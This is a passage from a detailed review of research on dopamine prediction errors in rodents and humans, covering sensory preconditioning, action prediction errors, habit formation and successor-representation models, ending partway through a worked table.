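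Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024) examined the effect of stimulation frequency in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency*. When something unexpected happens, dopamine neurons typically fire 10 to 20 times a second (10–20 Hz) for roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds. Studies in which animals work for stimulation often use 50 Hz or more. Millard and colleagues gave rats one-second bursts of stimulation, at 20 Hz for six rats and 50 Hz for five.

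All the rats learned that one sound led to sugar pellets and another to stimulation. They then learned to press one lever for pellets and another for stimulation. Both groups worked for stimulation when it took a single press. When the requirement rose to an average of five presses and then ten, the 20 Hz rats largely stopped pressing for stimulation but kept pressing for pellets. The 50 Hz rats kept pressing for both.

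In the final test, the sounds played while the rats could press either lever, though neither lever produced anything. A sound that makes an animal think of a particular reward should increase pressing on the lever for that reward, while a sound with only general value should increase pressing on both. The food sound led both groups to press the food lever more. In the 50 Hz group, the stimulation sound led the rats to press the stimulation lever more, as though stimulation were a specific reward. In the 20 Hz group, it had no reliable effect on pressing either lever.

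The 20 Hz stimulation was strong enough to affect learning. Nine other rats learned that one light meant sugar pellets and another meant grain pellets. A new sound then accompanied each light. Because the light already predicted the food, it should have blocked learning about the sound. Stimulation during one of the two foods restored learning about the sound paired with that food. Devaluing the food then reduced the rats' response to the sound, so they had learned which food it predicted. The restored learning was only just significant, on a one-tailed test, but Millard and colleagues repeated the result in the rats from the lever experiment.

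These nine rats also pressed for 50 Hz stimulation, and the rats that pressed most tended to be those in which 20 Hz stimulation had restored the most learning. This suggests that the two frequencies affected the same neurons. Seven recorded neurons fired about the same number of spikes during the second of stimulation at either frequency, but at 50 Hz the spikes were closer together at the start. In three rats, 50 Hz also released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens than 20 Hz did.

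Millard and colleagues conclude that a dopamine burst of natural strength can teach without being a reward. The main difficulty is how to measure natural strength. Stimulation at 20 Hz resembles the natural firing of dopamine neurons, but it released less dopamine in the accumbens than a food pellet did. Peak release at 50 Hz was about the same as with food. If release is the right measure, 20 Hz stimulation produced a weaker signal than food does, and its failure to make a sound valuable is less surprising. Millard and colleagues suggest that food causes additional release through processes within the accumbens. That would explain the difference, but it wouldn't show whether neuron firing or dopamine release normally trains learned value.

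Stimulation during learning might act as an extra reward, the r in the temporal-difference equation, or as an error, the δ. Usypchuk, Maes and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding Value or Prediction Error*, separated the two with a variation on blocking. In the critical group, rats received dopamine stimulation with the food, both when the first cue was presented alone and later when a second cue was added. If stimulation is an extra reward, the first cue comes to predict both food and stimulation, so the rats should not learn about the second cue. If stimulation imposes an error directly, the first cue's prediction cannot cancel that error, so the rats should learn about the second cue.

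The rats in the critical group did learn about the added cue, while three control groups showed ordinary blocking. The four groups totalled 36 rats, though one figure legend gives 44. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025), in *Dopamine and learning*, a commentary on research into the same question, also favour a prediction error as the explanation over a change in the reward's perceived value.

This is only indirect evidence about neutral cues. Usypchuk and colleagues used food and did not test what their rats had learned about it, so the error could have concerned how good the food was or which food it was. Their result also conflicts somewhat with the mouse experiment, in which the stimulation produced less dopamine once the odour predicted it. Stimulation can apparently become expected, at least when it comes alone. It is unclear why it did not become expected, or not enough to affect the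 result, when it came with food.

### Dopamine release in response to neutral sounds

Costa and colleagues avoided artificial signals by recording dopamine release with sensor proteins that glow more brightly when dopamine binds to them. They recorded from 14 rats in the nucleus accumbens and in the dorsomedial striatum, which lies above it. They also recorded further to the side, but excluded those signals from the analysis because they seemed to follow the rats' movements. The rats heard two pairs of sounds, a tone followed by a siren and clicks followed by white noise, 12 times each.

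At first, all four sounds triggered similar bursts of dopamine in the accumbens. The bursts shrank with repetition, as expected if dopamine responds to novelty. But they shrank faster and further for the siren and the noise, which the other sounds predicted, than for the tone and the clicks, which came without warning. The dorsomedial striatum showed the same pattern more weakly. When the siren later came to predict food, dopamine release in both regions also behaved much like a reward prediction error, though again less clearly in the dorsomedial striatum. The same regions therefore carried both kinds of signal.

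The predicted sounds always came second, so their position might have mattered more than their predictability. In another five rats, the experimenters ran three more trials in the usual order and then reversed each pair without warning, so that the siren came before the tone and the noise before the clicks. Dopamine responses to the siren and the noise, which had almost disappeared, returned at once. Responses to the tone and the clicks, which the rats could now begin to predict, became slightly smaller.

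For six other rats, the second sounds were swapped, so that the noise followed the tone and the siren followed the clicks. Each sound was familiar and in its usual position, so only the combinations were new. Dopamine release to the second sounds rose again, but the increase came one to three seconds after the sound began instead of within the first second. Costa and colleagues speculate that the rats needed time to recognise that the sound was not the one they had expected.

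These recordings are the best evidence that dopamine does more than permit learning. If it only had to be present for learning to occur, there would be no reason for its release to depend on whether one neutral sound predicted another. Among the six control rats that took the final test, those whose dopamine responses to predicted sounds had fallen most during the pairings later distinguished best between the tone and the clicks. This fits the idea that the dopamine signal drove the learning, but the recordings alone can't prove it, because a rat that learned well for some other reason would also find the sounds less surprising. The causal evidence comes from the stimulation and silencing experiments, which used different animals.

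The pattern appeared in all three groups of rats and with two sensors. There is less evidence from unconnected laboratories. Schoenbaum is an author of the 2017, 2020 and 2025 experiments and of the work by Usypchuk and colleagues, and Sharpe is an author of the work by Millard and colleagues. One exception is an experiment by Keiflin and colleagues in which, according to Sharpe and colleagues, stimulation linked a cue to the sensory properties of a reward, but that experiment used food rather than neutral events. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information beyond value* (2025), a review article, notes that few studies have tested whether dopamine helps animals learn even the value-neutral features of rewards.

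Modellers have extended the reward prediction error account to cover related findings. Dudhabhate and Costa nevertheless count learning without reinforcement among the strongest challenges to the account and think it will require a different framework. Their 2026 review is informative about the state of the debate, but one of the two also led the dopamine recordings.

### Salience and the value of a new sound

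Dopamine might signal salience instead of a prediction error. If salience means only how loud or striking a sound is, the recordings rule this out, because the same siren triggered more or less dopamine depending on what came before it. But many researchers include unexpectedness in salience, and Costa and colleagues agree that their results are generally compatible with that broader definition. They argue that the brain can only detect something unexpected by comparing it with a prediction, so salience in this sense includes a prediction error.

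That reply makes the disagreement partly about terminology, but it leaves open whether dopamine specifies what the brain learns. A signal that something unexpected has happened could trigger learning without doing so. The total amount of dopamine released in a region is a single quantity, so other neurons, which respond to the noise itself, would have to specify that the surprising event was white noise. None of these experiments shows that dopamine does more than determine when such associations change and how strongly.

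A defender of the reward account could also argue that the sounds were never neutral. A new sound might have value to a rat because it could carry useful information. The rats had also learned to collect pellets from the food port before the experiment began, and may have come to believe that sounds in the box generally meant food.

Suppose that every new sound is worth 0.2 to the rat, and take γ as 1 in the temporal-difference equation. Once the rat has learned that the siren follows the tone, the siren produces δ = 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. When the order changes and the siren arrives without warning, δ returns to 0.2. So a pure reward prediction error would match both the faster decline for predicted sounds and the recovery when the order changed.

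Costa and colleagues offer two replies. First, rats in the earlier experiment would not press a lever for a preconditioned sound, which suggests that such sounds have no value. Second, if the sounds had value, the response to the tone should have grown during the pairings, because the tone would predict the siren's value in addition to having its own (0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4), but the response shrank. Neither reply is conclusive, because a new sound might lose its value as it becomes familiar. That would shrink the response to the tone and leave the rats no reason to press the lever by the time of the test.

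The exchange of the second sounds is harder to explain in this way. When the noise replaced the siren after the tone, the rats had heard both sounds equally often, and neither had ever led to food. If new sounds have value, the two should have had about the same value, so δ should have stayed near 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, however small that value had become. Yet dopamine release increased. Most of the case against hidden value therefore depends on a slow response in six rats. A defender of the reward account could still argue that a new combination of sounds is valuable in itself, but then "value" would cover any surprise, and a reward prediction error would differ little from a sensory one.

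### An unexpected result at the final test

The 14 rats in the main recording experiment then learned that the siren meant food and the noise did not. Afterward, they heard the tone and the clicks without food. The six control rats spent more time at the food port during the tone, so they had used the earlier pairing to infer that food might follow. But their dopamine release did not differ between the tone and the clicks in either region. An earlier study of single dopamine neurons found that the preconditioned cue caused more firing than its control.

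If dopamine release followed inferred value, it should have been larger for the tone. Costa and colleagues suggest several reasons why it was not. The sensors may have missed a small difference, or the earlier study may have sampled neurons that supply other regions. Dopamine release can also differ from neuron firing because processes within the striatum affect release. Both sounds had also first occurred in sessions without food, and this shared history may have dominated the signal.

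In the other eight rats, the experimenters used a drug to suppress activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that rats need for this kind of inference. These rats no longer visited the port reliably more for the tone than for the clicks, and the tone released less dopamine in the accumbens than it did in the controls. Responses to the other sounds did not differ between the groups. Part of the controls' response to the tone therefore probably depended on inference, while their equally large response to the clicks may have come from something else, such as not having heard the clicks for several days.

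This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on a small difference between groups of six and eight rats. Those groups also leave out seven animals that had not learned clearly enough which sound meant food.

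## Dopamine and the repetition of past actions

Dopamine bursts can follow a surprising sound even when no reward is involved. An animal's own movement can also be surprising, if the animal would not usually make it in that situation. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara et al., 2025) describes a dopamine signal in mice that tracks this kind of surprise. The signal makes a mouse more likely to repeat what it has just done, whether or not a reward followed.

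### Predicting one's own actions

An action prediction error is the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly its brain predicted that action in the situation. Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, had already proposed that some dopamine neurons signal such an error and that it drives the formation of habits. In the version that Greenstreet and colleagues use, the learner stores a number A for each action in each situation, and updates it as follows:

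action prediction error = a − A

A ← A + ε × (action prediction error)

Here a is 1 for the action taken, and ε (epsilon) is the learning rate. Suppose that a mouse hears the same low sound on four trials and turns left each time. With ε = 0.5, the prediction of "left" changes like this:

| Trial | Water received | Prediction before | Error | Prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
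| 2 | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | No | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | Yes | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.94 |

The prediction rises and the error shrinks, as in reward learning. But the equations contain no reward or learned value, so swapping every "yes" and "no" in the water column would leave the other numbers unchanged. If the mouse then turned left at a sound it had never heard, the prediction would be 0 and the error would return to 1.

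### Recordings from the tail of the striatum

Thirsty mice began each trial by poking their noses into a central port, which triggered half a second of overlapping tones. Mostly low tones meant there was water at one side port, and mostly high tones meant it was at the other.

The researchers focused on the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part, which gets its dopamine from neurons that respond strongly to movement. They destroyed the tail in 11 mice before training. These mice learned more slowly than 10 controls and never became as accurate. Removing only the tail's dopamine supply in nine mice had a similar effect. Those mice still moved between the ports as quickly as controls, so their problem was with learning, not simply with moving.

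Recordings with a fluorescent dopamine sensor showed that dopamine in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, rose when water arrived and dipped when it didn't. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine hardly responded to water but rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain. Leaving out the sound made no significant difference to the tail's response.

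Dopamine release in the tail fell as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers allowed for changes in speed and turning angle. It should not have fallen if it merely accompanied movement. The response was also smaller when a mouse made the same choice as the last time it heard that sound. When white noise replaced one of the familiar sounds, the familiar turn again produced a larger burst. In the ventral striatum, the response to the noise was smaller than the response to the old sound, as expected of a reward prediction error, because the noise did not yet predict water.

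To test whether reward affected the dopamine signals, the researchers occasionally gave the mice three times the usual amount of water, or none. In other sessions, they tripled the water at one port after 100 trials. Dopamine in the ventral striatum changed in both cases, but dopamine in the tail of the striatum did not change significantly in either.

The researchers excluded eight mice with optic fibres aimed at the tail of the striatum because early recordings showed responses to reward. This makes it easier to conclude that the tail does not respond to reward. But microscopy of six of the eight brains confirmed that the fibres had missed the tail, which largely answers the worry, and other laboratories had also found no reward responses there.

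However, dopamine in the tail of the striatum also responds to threats, including in the same mice, so it does depend on some of what is good or bad for the animal. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that different groups of neurons may carry the threat and action signals, but they did not separate the two in these experiments.

### Stimulating the signal

To test whether the signal causes repetition, the researchers let the mice complete 150 ordinary trials, then began stimulating dopamine release in the tail on one side of the brain. The stimulation came as a mouse poked the central port, on trials when the sound called for a turn to the opposite side. Over the session, the mice increasingly favoured that side. They were no more likely to choose it on the stimulated trials, so the stimulation had not simply made them turn.

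Stimulating the ventral striatum at the same moment had no such effect, and neither did stimulating the tail of the striatum when the mouse reached a side port. Mice also neither sought out nor avoided a place where they received stimulation in the tail of the striatum. This differs from the stimulation that rats will press a lever to receive, and it suggests that the signal can strengthen an action without being a reward.

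The mice's natural dopamine fitted the same pattern. After a larger burst in the tail of the striatum, a mouse was more likely to repeat its choice and took a path more similar to its previous one. The evidence about choices comes from only four mice, though, and a correlation can't show that the bursts caused the repetition.

### Why repetition needs reward learning

A mouse that doesn't yet know the task turns the correct way about half the time. A learner driven only by action prediction errors strengthens wrong turns as much as correct ones, so it can't learn which way leads to water. When Greenstreet and colleagues simulated such a learner, its performance stayed at chance.

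A simulated learner that used only reward prediction errors mastered the task, and one that also used action prediction errors mastered it faster. The action prediction errors made no difference at first. Once reward had taught the learner to turn left somewhat more often at the low sound, they amplified that preference, because repetition began to strengthen the left turn more than the alternative.

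In the full model, control also shifts from the reward-trained system to the repetition system, because the reward-trained preferences for actions fade when reward prediction errors are small. This fading is an assumption, although earlier research gives it some support. Silencing neurons in the tail had little effect on the mice's choices early in training, and the effect grew consistently only after the mice were choosing correctly more than 65 per cent of the time. In expert mice, a drug that switched off the whole tail impaired performance, but switching off the dorsomedial striatum did not.

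A few trials that happened to go unrewarded would lower a learned value, but they would not weaken an association stored in this way, because it depends only on what the mouse did. In the corresponding part of the monkey brain, such associations can last more than 100 days without reinforcement. They still reflect past rewards indirectly, because the animal first repeated those actions to get a reward.

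Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that movement-related dopamine throughout the striatum may signal action prediction errors, which goes well beyond the evidence from recordings in its tail. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* models dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum as a form of reward prediction error, based on only part of the information available to the animal. *Scientists discover new way brain learns*, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's own account of the mouse work, describes a simpler division in which the nucleus accumbens signals only reward and the tail signals only movement. That division doesn't fit the tail's response to threats or the accumbens recordings in which dopamine tracked the predictability of neutral sounds.

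### Habits without learned value

The idea that repetition alone can build a habit is older than the mouse experiments. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig developed it into a computational theory, published in 2019 as *Habits without Values*, where "values" means learned values. They tested the theory on a computer simulation, not on living animals, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition, not reward* (2019).

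In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues propose that habits come from a system separate from goal-directed control. The habit system strengthens whatever the animal often does in a given situation, including actions that the goal-directed system chose. They object to the common view that a habit is an action with a high cached value, arguing that an agent with cached values is still choosing what it expects to be rewarding. They assign both cached values and planning with a world model to goal-directed control.

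Devaluation, the usual test for habits, cannot easily distinguish between these views. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants might be relying on an outdated cached value or merely repeating a past action. The views differ more clearly about what happens when an action is no longer rewarded. Its cached value should fall each time the expected reward fails to arrive, whereas a habit built on repetition should persist for as long as the animal keeps acting on it.

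Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which action A is rewarded half the time and action B is never rewarded. After 1,000 trials, the reward probabilities swap. The goal-directed system soon favours B, but the habit system keeps favouring A until the agent has been choosing B consistently for some time.

The signal in the tail of the striatum is a good candidate for how a brain might form such habits. But Greenstreet and colleagues did not report a devaluation test, so they have not shown that their mice had formed habits in the usual sense. According to Technology Networks' *Why do we keep doing things that don't feel rewarding*, the team was still investigating whether disrupting the signal stops habits from forming.

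The human evidence is mixed. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (2024), Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues trained people for five days to choose between shapes worth different numbers of points. Some pairs of shapes were worth the same, but one shape in the pair usually appeared beside a worse option and the other beside a better one, so people chose the first more often. When the two later appeared together, the 213 participants in the analysis tended to prefer the one they had chosen more often. This effect was about a tenth as strong as the effect of the points.

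Another task involved no points. Participants selected whichever figure the computer marked, and for one pair it marked the same figure 80 per cent of the time. When they could choose freely, they slightly favoured that figure, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.039).

The researchers' planned comparison of several mathematical models of the choices in the points task favoured reward learning without a habit component. A later, unplanned comparison added a model in which more weight on habit meant less on reward, and this model gave the best fit for 211 of the 213 people. The case for a separate habit process in that task therefore depends a good deal on how one models the choices.

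### Action surprise as part of reward learning

In *Action-modulated midbrain dopamine activity arises from distributed control policies*, Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar (2022) give movement-related dopamine a different role. They start from an actor-critic model, in which an "actor" selects actions, a "critic" estimates learned value, and one reward prediction error trains both. Researchers usually place both in the basal ganglia, a group of structures that includes the striatum. But the motor cortex and cerebellum also control movement, so the actor often has to learn from actions it did not choose.

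Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar's solution is to estimate the learned value of each action as well as each state. They assume that the actor's usual action, μ (mu), is the best one available, and that other actions are worth less the further they are from it:

Q(s, a) = V(s) − k(a − μ)²

Q is the learned value of taking action a in state s, and k sets how quickly it falls. Subtracting Q instead of V(s) from the reward and the value of the next state gives a new error:

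r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a) = δ + k(a − μ)²

Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar call the extra term action surprise. Suppose that V(s) = 1, k = 0.5, and the actor would normally go straight ahead (μ = 0). The motor cortex instead makes the animal veer to one side (a = 1), the animal receives a reward of 1, and the trial ends. The ordinary error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the actor learns nothing. In the new model, the expected value of veering was only 0.5, so the error is 0.5 and the actor shifts towards veering. Without the reward, the error would be −0.5 and the actor would shift away from veering. An action prediction error would strengthen veering with or without the reward.

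In this basic form, action surprise is part of reward learning because it corrects the estimate of how good the chosen action is. In simulations of steering and reaching, when another controller made every movement, learners with only the ordinary error failed, but the learner with action surprise succeeded even if that controller moved at random.

The model fits the tail of the striatum less well. It allows different neurons to carry the two parts of the error but requires them to release dopamine in the same area, and Greenstreet and colleagues found almost no reward-related dopamine in the tail. A later addition to the model, which gives action surprise extra weight in the actor, fits better. Lindsey and Litwin-Kumar interpret this extra weight as a push to imitate the other controller, much as developers train some AI systems to imitate people. In their simulations, the extra weight sped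 up learning from an expert. Such imitation can help an animal pursue reward, but reward does not determine which actions the imitation strengthens.

### A routine that has lost its purpose

Suppose a woman has checked the garden gate every night for ten years so that her dog can't get out. The dog dies, and months later she still finds herself at the gate after locking the kitchen door. Does she value having the gate shut?

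If repetition alone explains her behaviour, her brain has stored a link between a situation and an action. That link doesn't represent the dog, or even a closed gate. She would not ask a neighbour to check the gate while she was on holiday, or look for another gate to check if she moved house. Someone who cared about the gate being shut would find other ways to make sure it was. Unlike a value, even a strong habit of this kind doesn't give an agent an outcome to pursue by new means if the old ones fail.

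*The Addict in Us all* similarly distinguishes habits from goals, and also from cravings, since habits and cravings can each influence behaviour without the other. Some psychologists think that habits do depend on goals, a view that *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* disputes with evidence from several fields. But in the experiments reviewed in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019), cue-triggered tendencies to act persisted when the outcome became a little less attractive, but were substantially disrupted when it lost all its appeal. This might mean that the tendencies depended on the outcome all along, or that another system overrides a habit when enough is at stake. The woman would presumably stop walking to the gate each night if the path became dangerous, but that wouldn't prove that her walks had been serving a goal.

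A person can come to value a routine. She might come to treasure the walk as a way of remembering the dog, and then she would mind losing it. On an ordinary night, an observer could not tell whether she valued the walk or was only repeating it. Action prediction errors could explain why she kept walking to the gate long enough to grow attached to the walk, but not the attachment itself. Nebe and colleagues looked for this sort of change by asking people how much they liked the shapes and figures before and after training. Frequent choice had no detectable effect on liking in either task, even though it had affected what people chose.

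The gate routine would count as a value under shard theory's looser definition. But the theory explains values by reward, and repetition could have kept the routine going long after the reward was gone. Schroeder's theory of desire defines reward in terms of midbrain dopamine, which also rises in the tail of a mouse's striatum when the mouse makes an unexpected turn. The mouse surely does not want its turns to be unexpected, so Schroeder would have to exclude this dopamine from his definition.

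## Whether reward prediction error can account for the findings

The temporal-difference equation specifies how to compute an error, but it leaves open what counts as a state and how many errors a brain computes. Some defenders of the reward account keep a single reward prediction error and let it depend on what the animal believes about its situation. Others divide it into several errors, each about a different reward or feature of the task. A more radical proposal is that dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting events of any kind, including reward.

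### One error that depends on beliefs

In the simplest models, an animal always knows which state it is in. Real animals often have to guess, and a learner can allow for this by keeping a belief state, a probability for each state it might be in. *Belief state representation in the dopamine system* (2018) tested this idea in mice. Every trial began with the same odour, but the reward size changed between blocks of trials, so a mouse could use the first reward in a block to guess what would follow. On the second trial of a block, a bigger reward did not always cause a bigger dopamine response, as it should have if the mice had treated all trials as one state. Only a model with belief states reproduced this pattern, because in such a model a medium-sized reward can be smaller than a mouse expects if it believes it is in a large-reward block.

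In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025), mice chose between two options while the hidden state of the task switched from time to time. The models that best explained their choices updated probabilities after each outcome, and the same models best matched dopamine release.

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, applied similar reasoning to the effect of extra rewards. Mice first learned over five days that water usually followed an odour. For the next five days, one group also received water at other times without warning, while another group received extra water that a second odour announced. The first odour still predicted water as reliably as before in both groups. Yet in the mice that received unannounced water, that odour triggered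 less licking and less dopamine. Neither measure changed in the mice whose extra water was announced.

A temporal-difference learner can behave the same way. No water arrives at the moment the odour does, so the error is γV(odour) − V(waiting), where "waiting" is the time between trials. If V(odour) is 0.6, V(waiting) is 0.1 and γ is close to 1, the error is about 0.5. Unannounced water can arrive at any moment while the mouse waits. If this raises V(waiting) to 0.3, the error at the odour falls to about 0.3, even though V(odour) is unchanged. Announced water comes only after another odour and a delay, so it raises V(waiting) much less.

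The explanation works only if the model represents the waiting period suitably. Because theorists choose that representation, they can often find a set of states that fits the data, which makes the reward account harder to refute. Still, the 2025 commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* treats the result as reaffirming temporal-difference learning against recent challenges.

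Campbell and colleagues found evidence about the mechanism in D1 medium spiny neurons, striatal cells that connect directly to dopamine neurons. As mice learned that an odour predicted stimulation, these cells responded more strongly to the odour, as they would if they represented its learned value. When the researchers stimulated the cells in the nucleus accumbens, dopamine neurons fired a burst and were inhibited shortly afterwards. Dopamine neurons in untrained mice responded in much the same way. A dopamine neuron with this wiring in effect computes its present input minus its input a moment earlier. If the input is learned value, the result is roughly γV(s′) − V(s), the whole temporal-difference error apart from the reward. The relative strength of the burst and the inhibition would then set γ.

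Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, says in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) that the work strengthens the reward account, though how the brain determines a reward's value in the first place is still unclear. Kauê Costa, who led the dopamine recordings with neutral sounds, noted that the researchers measured the mice's facial expressions rather than their choices. Because the mice were awake, other brain regions could also have contributed.

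The circuit is better evidence for how the error is computed than for what the error is about. Its wiring subtracts recent input from present input, whatever that input represents. If some D1 neurons responded to a tone because it predicted a siren, the same wiring would produce an error about sirens. The experiments used stimulation in place of reward, so they don't rule this out.

A single reward error has more difficulty explaining sensory preconditioning. In Gershman's (2017) explanation, the learner tracks its uncertainty about values. When a tone leads to a light without reward, the learner can conclude that V(tone) should equal γV(light), whatever those values turn out to be. If food later raises V(light), the learner can raise V(tone) too, even though the tone is absent. This would explain why dopamine neurons fire when a preconditioned tone plays at the final test. But it gives the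 tone a learned value of its own, and rats did not press a lever for such a tone.

The explanation also doesn't cover the first stage, where the prediction error δ stays at zero whatever the rat believes. A defender must then assume that the sounds have some hidden value, but that assumption doesn't easily explain why dopamine rose in rats when two equally familiar sounds swapped places.

### What licking and food-port visits measure

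Researchers usually treat licking or visits to the food port as a measure of what an animal has learned. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that dopamine also affects such behaviour directly. If so, behaviour can change without a change in what the animal expects.

The researchers began with the mice that received extra water, because their licking had changed with the dopamine response to the odour even though the odour's reward stayed the same. On the last day of initial training, when the mice had little left to learn, they licked more on trials in which the odour triggered more dopamine (average correlation 0.33 across 14 mice). Four other studies showed the same tendency. Licking also increased in the quarter of a second after dopamine peaks that occurred between trials, when no odour was present.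 This increase was not reliable while mice were receiving announced extra water.

Such correlations could arise if the mice smelled the odour more clearly on some trials. In an earlier experiment that provides better evidence, researchers silenced dopamine neurons during the cue on a random half of the trials, and mice licked less on those trials than on the others. If dopamine affected licking only through learning, silencing should have reduced licking equally on both kinds of trial, since the mice could not know which kind was coming. Hennig and colleagues knew of no other study of this type that had silenced or stimulated the neurons on random trials.

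This weakens Qian and colleagues' case slightly, because licking and dopamine are no longer two independent signs of what the mice had learned. It matters less for the stimulation experiments with neutral sounds, because the rats took the final test later and without stimulation. Their natural dopamine could still have affected how often they visited the food port. But in the recordings by Costa and colleagues, the control rats visited the port more during the tone than during the clicks while releasing similar amounts of dopamine, so a direct effect of dopamine cannot explain the difference in that task.

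### Several errors about reward

Dopamine neurons in different places respond to different things, and Dudhabhate and Costa describe several attempts to explain this with learned values that different neurons handle in parallel. Each channel i has its own reward and its own estimate:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)

If the channel rewards add up to r and the channel values to V, the channel errors add up to the ordinary δ. The average over many neurons can therefore look like a single reward prediction error even when no individual neuron does.

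The proposals differ in how they divide the total. In a feature-specific model, each neuron's error depends on particular features of the situation, such as the animal's position or a visible landmark, so the neuron may appear to respond to the landmark itself. Threaded models keep separate predictions for different elements of a task or reward. In the "reward bases" model, each channel corresponds to a type of reward, and the animal weights the channels by its current needs. A thirsty animal could then favour a cue for water over a cue for food, which a learner with only one stored value cannot do.

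Models with separate error channels for different rewards handle errors about a reward's identity well. Suppose a rat expects a drop of grape drink and receives equally good tropical punch. If each drink has a value of 1, a single reward error is 1 − 1 = 0. With separate channels, the grape error is 0 − 1 = −1 and the punch error is 1 − 0 = 1. These errors sum to zero, but dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so they can increase their firing more than they can reduce it. Average firing should rise as a result.

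Takahashi and colleagues reported in 2017 that dopamine neurons in rats respond to such changes. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the task in which an odour indicated whether rats should go to the left or the right well for one or three drops of drink. The researchers occasionally changed either the number of drops or the flavour. The rats moved faster for three drops than for one, but they moved equally fast for either flavour and showed no preference between the flavours when they could drink both. The 30 neurons that the researchers identified as dopamine neurons still fired more after the flavour changed.

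Neurons that responded more when grape replaced punch also tended to respond more when punch replaced grape, which does not fit the simplest version of the channel models. In that version, a neuron that dealt only with grape should have increased its firing at the first change and reduced it at the second. Neither the firing of an individual neuron nor the average across neurons showed which flavour had arrived.

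A statistical classifier could distinguish the flavours using the pattern of activity across the 30 neurons, but only for drops whose flavour had changed, and only early in a block. By the last ten trials, its accuracy was at chance. The neurons' joint activity therefore carried information about the surprising flavour rather than about flavour in general. But the 30 neurons came from seven rats, so no part of any one brain ever received the whole pattern.

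Howard and Kahnt found a related signal in people in 2018. Participants learned which pictures predicted sweet or savoury food odours that they had rated as equally pleasant. When the researchers secretly swapped the odours, activity in the midbrain rose. Stalnaker and colleagues reanalysed the scans of 23 people using a classifier, which identified the unexpected odour from the pattern of activity about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It could not do so on later trials, or when only the strength of the odour had changed. But brain scans cannot isolate dopamine neurons, and the difference between the classifier's errors after a change of odour and after a change of strength was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

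*Ventral Tegmental Dopamine Neurons Participate in Reward Identity Predictions* (Keiflin, Pribut and colleagues, 2019) tested whether dopamine causes learning about reward identity. Rats first learned that a light meant sugar water. A sound then accompanied the light, which should have blocked learning about the sound. Stimulating dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area while the rats drank restored this learning in 20 rats, about as much as a real increase in reward did in another group. Stimulating the substantia nigra in 16 rats did not restore it, even though rats worked equally hard for stimulation in either place. A signal can apparently reinforce an action without teaching an animal what a cue predicts.

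The researchers then made sugar water unattractive to some rats in a new group. These rats responded less to the sound than the others did, so stimulation had taught them to expect sugar water in particular. Devaluing the sugar water did not reduce their responses to a light that had signalled it since the start of training. The experiment is useful independent support because most of the work on neutral sounds came from a different laboratory.

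*The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (Kahnt and Schoenbaum, 2025) concludes from such studies that dopamine transients carry much richer information than overall value. But the surprising events in the flavour and odour experiments were all rewards, so separate reward channels can explain most of the results. They cannot explain errors about neutral sounds in the same way. With no reward in any channel, every rᵢ and every Vᵢ is zero, and so is every error, however many channels there are.

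One could add a channel for sirens, with a "reward" of 1 whenever a siren sounds. The model would then predict errors about sirens, but "reward" in that channel would mean only that a siren had sounded.

### Errors about any event

Giving every event a channel of this kind produces the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For each pair of states, the learner stores M(s, j), the number of times it expects to be in state j from now on if it starts in s, with later visits counting for less:

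M(s, j) = E[1(s₀ = j) + γ1(s₁ = j) + γ²1(s₂ = j) + …], starting from s₀ = s

E stands for the average over possible futures, and 1(s₀ = j) is 1 if the first state is j and 0 otherwise. Everything after the first term is γ times the same sum, starting one step later. So:

M(s, j) = 1(s = j) + γE[M(s′, j)]

The learner does not know this average, but each transition from s to s′ gives it one sample. It can move its old estimate part of the way towards that sample, for all states j at once:

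M(s,·) ← M(s,·) + α[1(s) + γM(s′,·) − M(s,·)]

M(s,·) is the list of all predictions from s, and 1(s) is a list with 1 for state s and 0 for every other state. The expression in square brackets is the error. It has the same form as δ, but is a list of numbers and has no reward term.

To work out learned value, the learner stores the reward w(j) that it receives in each state and adds up the rewards of the states it expects to visit:

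V(s) = M(s, 1)w(1) + M(s, 2)w(2) + …

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) note in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* that this learner can solve sensory preconditioning. In the example below, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. Each event at first predicts only itself, and food counts as a reward of 1 in the state "light".

| Stage | Events | Error about the light | M(tone, light) afterwards | w(light) afterwards | V(tone) afterwards |
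|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first trial | tone, then light | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, second trial | tone, then light | 0.9 × 1 − 0.45 = 0.45 | 0.675 | 0 | 0 |
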